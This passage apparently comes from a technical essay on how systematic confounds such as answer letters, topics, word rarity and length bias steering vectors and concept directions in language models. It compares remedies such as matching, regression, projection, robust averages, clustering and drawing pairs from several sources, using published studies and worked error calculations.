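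The open-ended tests are more convincing on this point. The model wrote free answers, GPT-4 rated them from 1 to 10 for the target behavior, and the ratings moved in the intended direction for all seven behaviors. A preference for "A" is unlikely to explain this, because free answers have no letter to choose. A general tendency to agree could still explain part of the result for corrigibility.

Hao and colleagues found less transfer to new kinds of questions. They built vectors for Llama 3 8B and 70B from the same kind of multiple-choice data, and adding examples beyond about 80 to 100 helped little. The vectors worked on new multiple-choice questions but had no clear effect on 540 questions designed to resemble real use. A stable direction that mostly reflected the format of the training questions would produce these results, but a direction free of confounds might too, if the models represent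 the behavior differently in ordinary conversation.

Hao and colleagues also suggest that larger samples average out noise "or other unrelated features". This is true only of unrelated features whose gaps have a mean of zero.

### A planted topic

Topic is harder to balance than an answer letter because changing an example's topic requires rewriting the example. In the planted-topic experiment by Xenos and colleagues, skewed topics gave the steering vector a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction and nearly halved its benchmark score.

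Xenos and colleagues compared each concept with the average of all the concepts, not within pairs, so even a strong skew would cancel if every concept had the same mix of topics. The skew would affect the result only if the target concept and the comparison differed in their mix of topics.

Deleting the topic direction repaired the vector. With δ for the steering vector and u for the topic direction, scaled to length one, the corrected vector is

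δ − u (u · δ)

Its score was 0.583 on a scale that runs to 2, so the skewed examples still contained enough information about the concept, but the topic had masked it. A cosine of 0.849 leaves a component of at most √(1 − 0.849²), or 0.53, for everything other than the topic. Because Xenos and colleagues scale each vector to a fixed length before adding it, the concept gets about half the push it would get from a clean vector. Doubling the strength would restore that push but also double the push toward the topic.

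The corrected vector scored 0.018 higher than the uncorrected one from the natural mix, which reached 0.565. This may be because the natural mix also differed somewhat in topic between concepts, but with only ten concepts the difference could be chance. The deletion needed topic labels. A projection method by the same authors, which doesn't use them, reached 0.543 on the skewed data.

Xenos and colleagues varied the skew but not the number of examples, so their experiment doesn't test whether the damage persists as the sample grows. Under the additive model, the damage should become easier to see. A mean topic gap of 1.6 would produce a cosine with the topic direction of about 0.85 in the long run. With V at 25, as in the running example, the expected cosine is 0.65 for ten examples, 0.82 for 100 and 0.85 for 1,000.

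The paper also has an example without a planted confound. In the open model Qwen3-8B, the plain mean difference for the concept of date-related programming most favored the words "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". The vector clearly contained something other than dates. We can't tell from one list of words whether that was a shared gap or leftover noise. Xenos and colleagues also chose the example to illustrate their own method.

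### When success and the answer word coincide

Xenos and colleagues chose the skew in their data, but a confound can also come from the model's own answers. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, by Zhangdie Yuan and Andreas Vlachos, studies a model that gives almost the same answer to every question.

The task is to decide whether one statement follows from another (entailment) or conflicts with it (contradiction). For example, "Alice is a friend of Bob" entails "Bob is a friend of Alice", and "Alice is married to Bob" contradicts "Alice is married to herself". In a set of 16,384 items, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, recognized 99.7% of the entailments and none of the 4,957 contradictions.

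Yuan and Vlachos tried to repair this with a steering vector, computed at layer 13 of 16 as the mean activation from correct answers minus the mean activation from wrong answers. According to their appendix, each group contained 100 contradiction items. The model got the first group right with worked examples in the prompt and the second group wrong without them.

All the correct answers in this comparison are "contradiction", and all the wrong ones are "entailment". The gap in the answer word is as large as it can be and never varies, so adding more items of the same kind would leave all of it in the average. (The worked examples are a second systematic confound, since only one group had them.)

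The main text describes the groups differently, with mostly entailment items among the successes and mostly contradiction items among the failures. The model would then have answered "entailment" in both groups, so the answer word could not have entered the vector in this way. Yuan and Vlachos's explanation fits only the appendix's version.

When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to contradiction items, the model got all of them right. This doesn't establish that the vector repaired the model's reasoning, because applying it this way required knowing in advance which items were contradictions. They therefore propose a check called cross-rule transfer, which applies the vector to types of items that the model already handles well. A vector that improved the model's reasoning shouldn't make the model worse on those items.

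With the vector, the model's accuracy on 500 entailment items fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. All 298 errors were "contradiction" answers.

Three other results also suggest that the vector mainly changes the choice of answer word:

- On three other reasoning benchmarks with 100 items each, accuracy went from 0.50 to 0.50, from 0.71 to 0.29 and from 0.54 to 0.46. Each pair of numbers adds up to 1, as it would if the model reversed every answer.
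- The model writes out its reasoning before it gives a label. Steering only the label had the full effect, and steering only the reasoning had none.
- Qwen-3.5-9B-Instruct often answered "contradiction" when it shouldn't have. Its vector pushed the other way, and its accuracy on entailment items rose from 45.2% to 74.2%.

Yuan and Vlachos also added a constant directly to the scores of the two label words, which gave exactly the same accuracies on the three benchmarks as the steering vector. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two interventions strong enough to force the same answer on every item will have the same accuracy. A more direct test, which they leave to future work, would be to measure the cosine between the steering vector and γ(contradiction) − γ(entailment), the difference vector of the label words themselves.

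The results above are for a steering strength of 1.5, and the effect of weaker steering is unclear. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without harming the entailments, but their table lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and 68.3% at 1.5. If the 100% includes entailment items, weaker steering did correct the model.

A pure preference for one label could do that too. Suppose the model scores "contradiction" higher on real contradictions than on entailments, but never high enough to choose it. Adding a small constant to that score could then make every answer correct, and adding a large one would make every answer "contradiction".

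One of Yuan and Vlachos's control experiments is harder to explain. They assigned the labels "success" and "failure" at random, and the resulting vector still turned every "entailment" answer on the test items into "contradiction". With random assignment, the expected difference in answer words between the two groups is zero, so any difference that remains should be due to chance. But they rescale every vector to a fixed length, which enlarges a small difference. If the answer word accounts for most of the variation in the activations, the rescaled vector could point mostly along the answer-word direction. Its sign would be random, and repeating the shuffle many times would show whether the vector sometimes pushes answers toward "entailment" instead.

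### Three corrections without results

Yuan and Vlachos list three possible corrections: balancing the successes and failures by class, removing the part of the vector that lies along the output directions of the label words, and adding versions of the items with swapped labels. They report no results for any of the three.

They also tried extracting the vector with principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, but this still reduced accuracy on entailments to 44.2%. When they renamed the labels "Yes" and "No" or "A" and "B", the model could not recognize any contradictions.

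Balancing would be difficult with this model. Separating being right from answering "contradiction" requires entailment items that the model wrongly calls contradictions, and it got only about 30 of the 11,427 entailments wrong (about 0.3%). More data would help only by providing more of these errors to select. Adding items in the original proportions would leave the bias unchanged.

### Content and noise in *Causal-Steer*

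In *Causal-Steer*, Wang, Yao and Chen (2026) describe two problems with style vectors that roughly correspond to bias and variance. The first, "content pollution", occurs when the texts in a pair differ in content as well as style, so the difference vector includes both. The second, the "robustness problem", is that noise and outliers can make a vector unstable even when it isolates style.

Their mathematical model blurs this distinction because it represents each difference vector as a shared style signal plus sample-specific content noise. Zero-mean content noise is an idiosyncratic confound, but a content difference shared by all samples would count as part of the style signal.

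Their method treats content and noise separately. To handle content, they train a small add-on to the model's weights on text in one style, then give the model the same input with and without the add-on and subtract the activations. To handle noise, they keep only the eight directions in which the difference vectors vary most. They then replace the mean with the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

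The median limits the influence of outliers, but it can't remove a shared confound. If every vector shifts by the same amount, the median shifts with them. The comparison on identical inputs can remove shared content if the add-on has learned only the style. An add-on trained on long formal texts and short informal ones might learn length too. Wang, Yao and Chen report a similar effect in a rival method that also trains add-ons. Its answers were about 100 tokens long, like those in its training data, while other methods produced about 500.

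They tested the parts of their method by leaving them out one at a time. GPT-4.1 rated the difficulty of the resulting explanations from 1 to 10:

| Version | Steered toward complex (higher is better) | Steered toward simple (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 8.42 | 2.77 |
| Without the comparison on identical inputs | 7.90 | 2.85 |
| Without the reduction to eight directions | 8.18 | 2.81 |
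| Mean instead of geometric median | 8.24 | 2.82 |

Leaving out the comparison on identical inputs had the largest effect of the three on difficulty, though the differences were small when steering toward simple explanations. Reducing to eight directions mattered more for quality. Without that step, the accuracy rating of the simple explanations fell from 6.85 to 5.20. The ratings are consistent with two separate problems, but they measure the model's output, not how much content or noise each vector contains.

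Their formality experiment is more informative about averaging because the dataset had 16,000 sentence pairs. When steering toward formal language, a version of contrastive activation addition reached a formality rating of 6.83, compared with 8.61 for the full method. If V were 25, as in the running example, V/n would be 0.0016, so a shortage of pairs is very unlikely to explain the gap.

A systematic confound is one possible reason. GPT-4.1 had rewritten the pairs as answers to questions and was allowed to expand them. If it tended to make the formal answers longer, averaging more pairs would not remove the length difference. But the add-on may produce a better vector for unrelated reasons, and the two methods were nearly equal when steering toward informal language, at 2.30 and 2.22.

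### Varying balance and number together

None of these studies varied both the size of a known confound and the number of examples in the same experiment. Answer letters would make this easy, because reordering the options changes how often each letter marks the target answer without changing the questions. One could take 1,000 questions, let "A" mark the target answer in 50%, 60% or all of them, and compute vectors from random subsets of 10, 100 and 1,000. Questions where neither answer shows the behavior would give a separate estimate of the letter direction.

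If the additive model is right, the error along the letter direction should keep shrinking in the 50% condition, level off in the 60% condition and stay constant when "A" always marks the target. If the error in the 60% condition kept falling toward zero, the model would be wrong about what remains after averaging.

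## What can remove a confound that averaging leaves?

Someone who knows that a list of pairs is confounded by rarity can choose better pairs, correct for the rarity gap in each pair, or remove the rarity direction from the average. All three work under the right conditions, but someone must first identify and measure the confound. Researchers also use general-purpose techniques that don't require this, such as robust averages and clustering, but these usually leave a shared confound in place.

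### Matching and balancing

The most direct remedy is to use pairs with a gap of zero. For rarity, this means looking up how common each word is and keeping only pairs whose words are about equally common. In the running example, matching reduces both the mean gap β and the spread of the gaps to zero. The squared error falls from 0.25 + 25/n to 24/n. With 100 pairs it is 0.24 instead of 0.50, and it approaches zero as the list grows.

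Using a different form of the same word sometimes removes the confound. For example, replacing "ami" with "Ami", as it appears at the start of a sentence, matches the capitalization of "Freund". The match isn't perfect, because the capital marks the start of a sentence in "Ami" and a noun in "Freund", and a model may represent the two differently.

The rarity gaps don't all have to be zero, as long as they sum to zero. A pair with a negative gap, such as (widower, widow), can offset (actor, actress). The mean difference vector depends only on the two lists of words, so under the additive model exact balance has the same effect on it as matching, and the squared error is again 24/n.

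Someone who can't find offsetting pairs can balance a list by shortening it. If the gaps follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, dropping the 30% of pairs with the largest gaps brings the mean of the rest to zero. The squared error is then about 34/n. For a list of 100 pairs, this lowers the error from 0.50 to 0.34, but for a list of ten, it raises the error from 2.75 to 3.4. The break-even point is about 37 pairs. On a shorter list, dropping pairs still removes the rarity, but it adds enough noise to increase the error in the direction as a whole.

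Some gaps cannot be balanced, such as the extra letter in English plurals or the rarity of French words in mostly English training data. Balancing one property also doesn't guarantee that the others are balanced. Xenos and colleagues warn that hidden imbalances can remain in a dataset even after explicit balancing.

### Regression on the gap

If the list has to stay as it is, one can measure each pair's gap b_i and fit the equation

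d_i = a + b_i g + residual

by ordinary least squares, separately for each coordinate of the vectors. The slope g estimates how far one unit of the gap moves a difference vector, and the intercept a estimates the difference vector of a pair with no gap. The intercept is therefore the estimate of the concept direction.

This correction removes the bias but adds noise. The variance of the intercept is the plain mean's variance from sources other than rarity, multiplied by

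1 + (mean gap / spread of the gaps)²

where the spread is the standard deviation of the gaps. With the mean gap at 0.5 and the other noise at 24/n, the cost depends heavily on the spread:

| Spread of the gaps | Factor | Squared error with 100 pairs | Pairs needed to beat the plain mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.30 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.48 | 95 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 1.2 | about 380 |
| 0.1 | 26 | 6.2 | 2,400 |
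| 0 | none | no estimate | never |

The plain mean's squared error with 100 pairs is about 0.5 in every row. The factor grows because the intercept describes a pair with a gap of zero. When the spread is 1, many pairs have gaps close to zero on either side. When the spread is 0.1, nearly all the gaps lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so the fitted line extends far beyond the data, and a small error in its slope becomes a large error at zero. With no spread, every pair contains the same mixture of concept and confound, so no calculation on those pairs alone can separate them.

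In the French to German list, the capitalization gap is 1 for the six nouns and 0 for the other four pairs. The regression intercept is the average of those four pairs, so regression here amounts to leaving out the nouns. The mean gap is 0.6 and the spread is 0.49, which multiplies the variance by 2.5, the same as going from ten pairs to four. If nouns also differ between French and German in some other way, the regression's capitalization coefficient includes that difference too.

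Errors in the measured gaps, such as those from using the wrong corpus, weaken the correction. If random measurement error makes up a fifth of the variance of the measured gaps, the slope is a fifth too small and the intercept keeps a rarity component of 0.1. The same regression can include several confounds, but each adds a coefficient to estimate, and a list as short as Park and colleagues' eleven gender pairs has too little data to estimate many.

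### Deleting the confound's direction

Projection, which also removed the planted topic direction, requires an estimate of the rarity direction f but no measurements of the individual pairs. With f scaled to length one, projection replaces a mean difference vector v with v − f (f · v), which removes everything along f, including noise. If c and f are at right angles, this leaves c plus noise in other directions, and the squared error is 24/n, as with matched pairs.

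If they aren't at right angles, projection also deletes part of the concept. Suppose c and f have a cosine of 0.3 and β is 0.5. In the long run, the uncorrected estimate c + 0.5f is 22.5 degrees from the concept. Projection removes the rarity but also the part of c that lies along f, and the result is still 17.5 degrees off. For other overlaps the comparison can go either way:

| Cosine between c and f | Angle from c before projection | Angle from c after projection |
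|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 29° | 17.5° |
| 0 | 27° | 0° |
| 0.3 | 22.5° | 17.5° |
| 0.6 | 17° | 37° |

If the true direction has a cosine of 0.3 with the confound direction f, projecting out f improves the estimate v only when the contamination β is larger than about 0.37. This is hard to check, because f · v gives only the sum of the overlap and the contamination. Regression avoids the problem by subtracting βf instead of everything along f.

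The rarity direction also has to be accurate. If Park and colleagues' 32 synonym pairs were as noisy as the pairs in the running example, the direction estimated from them would have a cosine of only about 0.75 with the true f. Deleting it from c + 0.5f would shorten the unwanted component from 0.5 to 0.33.

### Finding the direction to delete

Some methods search for the unwanted directions directly. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for parallelograms in the internal activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The step from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the step from Switzerland to Bern, but it wasn't, partly because of word length. "Vienna" is one letter shorter than "Austria", while "Bern" is seven letters shorter than "Switzerland".

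They corrected this with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that distinguish one relation from another and drops those along which difference vectors vary within a relation. The difference vectors then formed much tighter clusters. But the method treats only variation within a relation as noise. If every capital had exactly three letters fewer than its country, and other relations had no such gap, the length gap would help distinguish the country-capital relation from the others, so the method would keep it. The method helps with gaps that vary within a relation, many of which averaging would have reduced anyway.

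Double-Hard Debias, the method that Wang and colleagues developed after retraining embeddings with extra "boy" sentences, searches for a frequency direction among the principal components, which are the directions in which the word vectors vary most. The procedure for GloVe vectors was:

1. Take the 500 words most associated with men and the 500 most associated with women.
2. Delete one leading principal component from these words, apply Hard Debias to remove the gender direction, and let a clustering algorithm sort the words into two groups.
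3. Repeat this for each leading component, and choose the one whose deletion makes the two groups match the original male and female labels least.
4. Delete that component from the whole vocabulary, and apply Hard Debias again.

Deleting the second component worked best. Wang and colleagues then used the vectors in a system that identifies which person a pronoun refers to, and measured how much better it did when the pronoun fitted a gender stereotype about a profession. On one type of sentence, this advantage was about 29 points with the original vectors, 19.7 with Hard Debias and 7.7 with Double-Hard Debias. On another type, it was 15.2, 2.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. Performance on a standard test of the same task barely changed.

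These improvements are large, but they don't establish that the deleted component represented word frequency. Wang and colleagues chose it because deleting it reduced gender clustering, and they relied on earlier work for the link between leading components and frequency. They could have tested that link directly by correlating the second component with the logarithm of the word counts.

### Contrastive covariance steering

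The method that Xenos and colleagues tested on skewed topics, contrastive covariance steering, needs no labels for the confound, but it does need examples of several other concepts. It starts with δ, the mean activation for the target concept minus the average of all the concept means. For each concept it computes a scatter matrix S, which records how far that concept's activations lie from the overall average in every direction. It then forms

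A = S(target) − r × (average S of the other concepts)

and finds the k eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues. These are the directions in which the target's activations spread out while those of the other concepts mostly don't. The steering vector is the part of δ that lies in the space of these k directions.

Xenos and colleagues compared the method with six other steering methods on three open models and four benchmarks, and it scored highest in all twelve combinations. On AxBench's scale of 0 to 2, it beat the plain difference of means by 0.36 to 0.47 points. A simple instruction in the prompt scored higher than the method on AxBench, but not on the tests of personality, emotion and truthfulness. In a blind study with 23 human raters, the method won 58% to 67% of comparisons against each of four alternatives, including no steering.

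Whether it removes a systematic confound depends on how the other concepts vary. Suppose the target's examples are shifted by β along f, the other concepts have no average shift, and the examples of every concept have a standard deviation of s along f. The matrix A then gives f a score of

β² + s² − r s²

This score is negative only if r exceeds 1 + (β/s)², which is the same factor as in the regression. For β = 0.5, the threshold is 1.25 when s is 1 and 26 when s is 0.1. An r just above the threshold still leaves much of the confound, because the leading eigenvectors can combine c and f.

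With r = 1, the score is β², so the method would favor the confound unless the other concepts varied more along f than the target did. Yet with r fixed at 1 and k at 32, the method beat all the other steering methods in ten of the twelve settings. Much of its advantage may come from removing noise, since 32 directions out of several thousand can contain little of the noise. The topic experiment is better evidence about confounds. The method reduced the steering vector's cosine with the planted topic from 0.849 to 0.071, so it can remove a confound when the other concepts vary enough along the confound's direction.

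### What the causal inner product can do

Park and colleagues' causal inner product makes separable concepts orthogonal, so one might expect it to separate gender from rarity. It doesn't, because an inner product measures vectors without changing them. Suppose c and f are exactly orthogonal under it. The mean difference vector is still c + βf, and its product with f is

⟨c + βf, f⟩ = β ⟨f, f⟩

which isn't zero. The steering vector has the same problem. Multiplying the estimate by Cov(γ)⁻¹ gives Cov(γ)⁻¹c + β Cov(γ)⁻¹f, and the second term is β times the vector one would use to make a model prefer rare words.

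The product does change how much the contamination affects the estimate's direction. In the earlier example, it lowered the estimate's cosine with f from 0.45 to 0.16. If the vocabulary varied only a tenth as much along f as along other directions, the product would instead raise the cosine to 0.85.

The causal inner product is more useful for measuring contamination when f is already available. If it makes c and f orthogonal, then

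β = ⟨v, f⟩ / ⟨f, f⟩

and subtracting βf leaves exactly c. This would remove the cost of projection, even for a concept and a confound with an ordinary cosine of 0.3. Park and colleagues didn't use their product this way, and the result would depend on whether Cov(γ)⁻¹ really makes the two directions orthogonal.

Park and colleagues' main evidence is a heatmap of the inner products between all 27 concept directions. Most are close to zero, and the exceptions fall into groups, such as the ten concepts that involve verbs and the four language pairs. They also checked that scores along the gender and English-to-French directions are uncorrelated over the 32,000 tokens of LLaMA-2. This adds no independent evidence, because with their choice of inner product, the covariance of the two scores equals the inner product of the two directions.

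*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues) uses a six-token vocabulary in six dimensions to show why whitening can make directions orthogonal without causal separability. Whitening makes all six token vectors orthogonal, so any grouping of the tokens gives the expected orthogonal directions, whatever the tokens mean. Real vocabularies have more tokens than dimensions, so the result holds only approximately. But random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway, with a typical cosine of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma-2B.

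They then reran the code of a related paper on categories and hierarchies of concepts. The expected right angles also appeared for joy and sadness, for categories filled with unrelated objects, and for a model whose unembedding vectors were random. The emotion result is the least convincing, since two categories can exclude each other without having opposite directions. The random-vector result is hard to dismiss, because an untrained model can't have learned which concepts are separable.

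The groups in Park and colleagues' heatmap show that whitening did not make every pair of concepts orthogonal, but this is weaker evidence against the criticism than it seems, because random vectors would probably produce some of the same groups. Some of the lists probably share words. The example pairs for two of the verb concepts are (accept, accepts) and (accept, accepted), so both difference vectors contain the vector of "accept" with a minus sign. If all three word vectors had equal length and were at right angles, the two difference vectors would still have a cosine of 0.5.

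A value near zero in the heatmap doesn't show that the lists are clean either. Two unrelated concepts that each have a rarity contamination of 0.5 have a long-run cosine of 0.20 under the ordinary dot product. If the vocabulary varies ten times as much along f, the cosine under the causal product is only 0.02, which is about what random vectors would give in LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions.

### Medians and trimmed averages

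A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme values. Like the geometric median, it can't remove an unwanted difference that most of the pairs share. In the ten gender pairs from Double-Hard Debias, the mean gap in word length is 1.1 letters. Leaving out the largest and smallest gaps reduces the mean to 0.75, and the median is 0.5.

A median can add a bias that the mean doesn't have. If nine gaps are +1 and one is −9, the mean is zero but the median is +1.

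With long vectors, a robust average may hardly respond to the gaps. The geometric median gives less weight to difference vectors farther from the center. In the running example, a typical distance is 5, and nearly all of it comes from noise unrelated to rarity. A pair whose rarity gap is three standard deviations from the mean has a distance of about 5.7, so its weight is only 13% lower than that of a pair at the typical distance.

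In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a related technique, which scales every difference vector to length one before averaging so that a few very long vectors don't dominate the average. It improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts on Gemma 3 27B, by as much as 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, and none of the other concepts lost more than one point. They found no reason to use it by default on the other two models, whose difference vectors varied less in length. The scaling changes how much each pair counts, but it doesn't remove a component that all the pairs share.

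### Keeping the pairs that agree

Robertson and colleagues also tried clustering. For each concept, they applied each of five pairs of contrasting instructions to 100 questions. They averaged the differences for each pair, kept the largest group of pairs whose averages all had cosines above 0.7 with one another, and discarded the rest.

The effect was small and varied between models. It was largest for a vector that makes Gemma 2 2B hallucinate, where dropping two of the five instruction pairs raised the steering score by 3.19 points. On Gemma 3 27B, clustering selected different pairs for the same concept and lowered the score by 1.34 points in matched tests. Robertson and colleagues therefore recommend a short pilot test before using clustering. It passed this test for only 6 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, and apart from the 3.19-point gain, the gains were between 0 and 1.6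 points.

Clustering can remove a confound that affects a minority of the pairs, but it can make a majority confound worse. Suppose four of the five instruction pairs give c + 1.2f, perhaps because their positive instructions all ask for longer answers, and the fifth gives c alone. The plain average has a contamination of 0.96. The four contaminated pairs give identical vectors, while the clean pair's vector has a cosine of only 0.64 with them, so clustering discards the clean pair and raises the contamination to 1.2.

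*Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a similar weakness. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of features from a large learned dictionary. The method keeps the features whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples, and sets the others to zero. A systematic confound also produces this kind of difference, so the method is likely to keep the confound's features.

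In tests on Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 1,000 features improved the mean difference for five of six behaviors. The average success rate rose from 19.7% to 23.3%. Each behavior had only 50 test prompts, so one prompt changes a behavior's success rate by two percentage points. Keeping more features gave mixed results, and for refusal every setting was worse than the plain mean. The method may well reduce noise, but its selection rule can't distinguish the concept from a confound that accompanies it.

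### The first principal component

Another alternative to the mean is the first principal component of the difference vectors. The usual calculation first subtracts the mean from the difference vectors, which removes both c and βf and leaves only the variation between pairs. In the running example, the rarity gaps have a variance of 1 along f, while the other 24 units of variance are spread over thousands of directions. With enough pairs, the first principal component is therefore close to the confound direction f rather than to the concept.

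Hard Debias and Double-Hard Debias use a version that doesn't subtract the mean. The shared part c + 0.5f therefore contributes to the direction, but so does the spread of the rarity gaps. In the long run, the direction is about 52 degrees from the concept, compared with 27 degrees for the plain mean. If real embeddings behave like this, deleting a frequency component first would help Hard Debias more than it would help a method based on averages.

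In Im and Li's multiple-choice tests, the model gave the target answer an average probability of 71% with the mean difference, 56% with a trained classifier, and 53% with the first principal component of either the differences or the activations themselves. In their plot for corrigibility, the direction in which the target and opposite answers differed was nearly perpendicular to the first principal component of the differences.

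The answer letters may be part of the explanation. When the letters are balanced, the letter gap averages zero but takes one of two opposite values in each difference vector. This could easily be the largest source of variation between difference vectors, in which case the first principal component would point along the letter direction. Steering with it would favor one letter regardless of the behavior, so the target answer would have a probability of around 50%.

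Robertson and colleagues saw a similar failure when they averaged the differences for each question, subtracted the overall mean, and took the direction of greatest variation. This direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.12 with the ordinary steering vector, and its steering score averaged 18.8 points lower across eight concepts.

A direction that fails as an estimate of the concept can still help find a confound. Someone who listed the tokens the first principal component favors might recognize a confound such as rarity or an answer letter, and could then measure its gap in each pair. This search would miss a gap that is the same in every pair, because such a gap adds nothing to the variation between pairs.

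## Is it better to collect more pairs or cleaner ones?

A large set of contaminated pairs often gives a more accurate concept direction than a small set of clean ones. The small, clean set can still be better for studying how the concept relates to the confound. Many confounds depend on where the pairs came from, and in those cases it helps to collect pairs from several sources instead of extending one list.

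### Twenty clean pairs or 2,000 contaminated ones

Suppose a researcher can either check words by hand and get 20 gender pairs with a mean rarity gap of zero, or generate 2,000 pairs automatically with the mean gap of 0.5 from the running example. Individual difference vectors are equally noisy in both sets (V = 25).

| Set of pairs | Total squared error | Cosine with c | Squared error along rarity |
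|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clean | 1.25 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| 100 clean | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| 2,000 contaminated | 0.2625 | 0.89 | 0.2505 |
| Unlimited contaminated | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.25 |

The 2,000 contaminated pairs have about a fifth of the total error of the 20 clean ones. Matching them would take about 95 clean pairs, and matching a contaminated set of any size would take at most 100, the crossover count. Cleaning can therefore help even if it discards most of the pairs. If a filter removed 95% of the 2,000 pairs and the remaining 100 had a mean gap of zero, the total error would fall slightly.

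The answer changes quickly with the size of the gap. With a mean gap of 0.1, the 2,000 pairs have an error of only 0.0225, and matching that would take about 1,100 clean pairs.

Along the rarity direction, however, the 20 clean pairs are five times as accurate as the large set. Suppose the researcher wants to know whether the model's gender direction itself leans toward rare words. The right answer is 0. The clean set typically gives 0 ± 0.44, while the large set gives 0.5 ± 0.04, another narrow interval around the wrong value.

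Someone with both sets and a good estimate of the rarity direction f can combine the two sets. The large set supplies everything except the component along f, with an error of 24/2,000, or 0.012. The small set supplies that component, with an error of 1/20, or 0.05. The total error is 0.062, about the same as for 400 clean pairs. This works only if rarity is the only systematic confound in the large set, but a few carefully checked pairs can then be useful even to someone who already has thousands.

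### Pairs from several sources

A source is one way of getting pairs, such as a published word list or a single prompt to a chatbot. A list of job titles would include (actor, actress) and (steward, stewardess), where the female word is rarer. A list of waterfowl would include (drake, duck) and (gander, goose), where the female word is more common because it is also the general name for the bird. Rarity is a systematic confound within each list. But across many such lists, the mean difference in rarity between male and female words may vary around zero, in which case rarity is an idiosyncratic confound.

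Let τ be the standard deviation of the mean gaps of different sources, and suppose that these mean gaps average zero. With S sources that contribute equally to a total of n pairs, the expected squared error is

τ²/S + V/n

The first term shrinks only when someone adds sources. With τ at 0.5 and V at 25, it works out like this:

| Sources | Pairs from each | Total pairs | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
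| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.2525 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.275 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.0275 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.0275 |

A total of 100 pairs from ten sources is as good as 1,000 from one. Adding another 9,000 pairs from that single source barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 over ten sources cuts it by more than four fifths.

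Adding a source usually takes more work than adding a pair. If adding a source takes as much work as collecting K pairs from it, the best number of pairs per source is √(K · V/τ²). For K = 25 this gives 50 pairs, after which it is better to add another source.

All of this assumes that the sources' mean gaps average zero. If they average 0.3 instead, with a standard deviation of 0.4, a single source has the same expected β² of 0.25 as before, but adding more sources can't bring the error below 0.09. The sources must also be independent. Ten lists that all borrow from BATS are close to one source, and so are ten prompts to the same chatbot if it keeps repeating the same pairs.

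### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists have argued about a very similar problem for decades. Herbert Clark gave it its usual name in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* (Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni, 2017) explains it with an imaginary brain-imaging study. Participants see the words "chair", "house" and "tree" and the words "run", "pay" and "speak", and one brain region responds more strongly to the first three. The researchers would like to conclude that the region responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs.

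The usual analysis treats the participants as a sample from a larger population but treats the words as fixed, as if no other nouns and verbs were of interest. Testing more participants then gives more certainty about these six words but not about nouns and verbs in general, because "chair" may have some peculiarity that affects every participant.

Clark's argument, as Schuurman (2011) summarizes it, is that the words are a sample too. Researchers often run one test across participants, with a statistic called F1, and another across words, with a statistic called F2. A significant F1 supports a conclusion about new participants with the same words, and a significant F2 supports one about new words with the same participants. For a conclusion about both, Clark recommended

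minF′ = (F1 × F2) / (F1 + F2)

In a large study, where the threshold for significance at the 5% level is about 4, an F1 of 8 and an F2 of 5 are both significant, but the resulting minF′ of 3.1 is not. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that F1 and F2 can produce at least ten times as many false positives as intended, which at the 5% level means a false positive in at least half of the experiments. These were extreme cases, and they also found that minF′ is too cautious when words vary little.

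For a concept direction, the pairs correspond to the participants and the sources to the words. Simulations by Westfall and colleagues fit this comparison. When the stimuli varied moderately, accounting for that variation reduced the standardized effect by 17% on average with 16 participants and 64 stimuli, and by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli. The usual analysis was furthest off in studies with many participants and few stimuli, much as V/n is furthest off for a long list of pairs from one source.

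Even a small dependence between pairs matters in a long list. With τ at 0.5 and V at 25, the errors of two pairs from the same source have a correlation of only about 0.01, yet 1,000 pairs from that source are only as informative as about 92 independent ones. Westfall and colleagues note that the standard analysis becomes correct if every participant sees different stimuli. The equivalent here would be to take every pair from a different source, which makes the error (τ² + V)/n.

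Adding more words solves Clark's problem only if the words have different peculiarities. "Chair", "house" and "tree" all name things you can touch, so a longer list of such nouns would still confound being a noun with being concrete.

Schuurman also describes a reply by the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues, who note that experimenters rarely draw their words at random. They match the words in the two conditions on properties such as frequency, or rotate them through the conditions, and this greatly reduces the bias in F1. Matching helps with sources in the same way, because a source whose pairs all have a rarity gap of zero adds nothing to τ² through rarity.

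Baayen's more recent *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* recommends multilevel models over separate tests by participant and by word. Multilevel models estimate several kinds of variation together, so a single model could estimate the variation between sources and between pairs, though with two or three sources the estimate of τ would be very rough.

### Does steering improve with more examples?

In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (earlier titled *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*), Bas and Novak (2025) varied the number of examples used to compute a steering vector. They studied 50 behaviors, from talking like a pirate to deception. For each behavior, they wrote five prompts that elicit it and five that elicit the opposite or something neutral, then combined each prompt with 20 questions to make 200 examples. They computed the steering vectors from mean differences at layer 15 of Llama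 3.1 8B.

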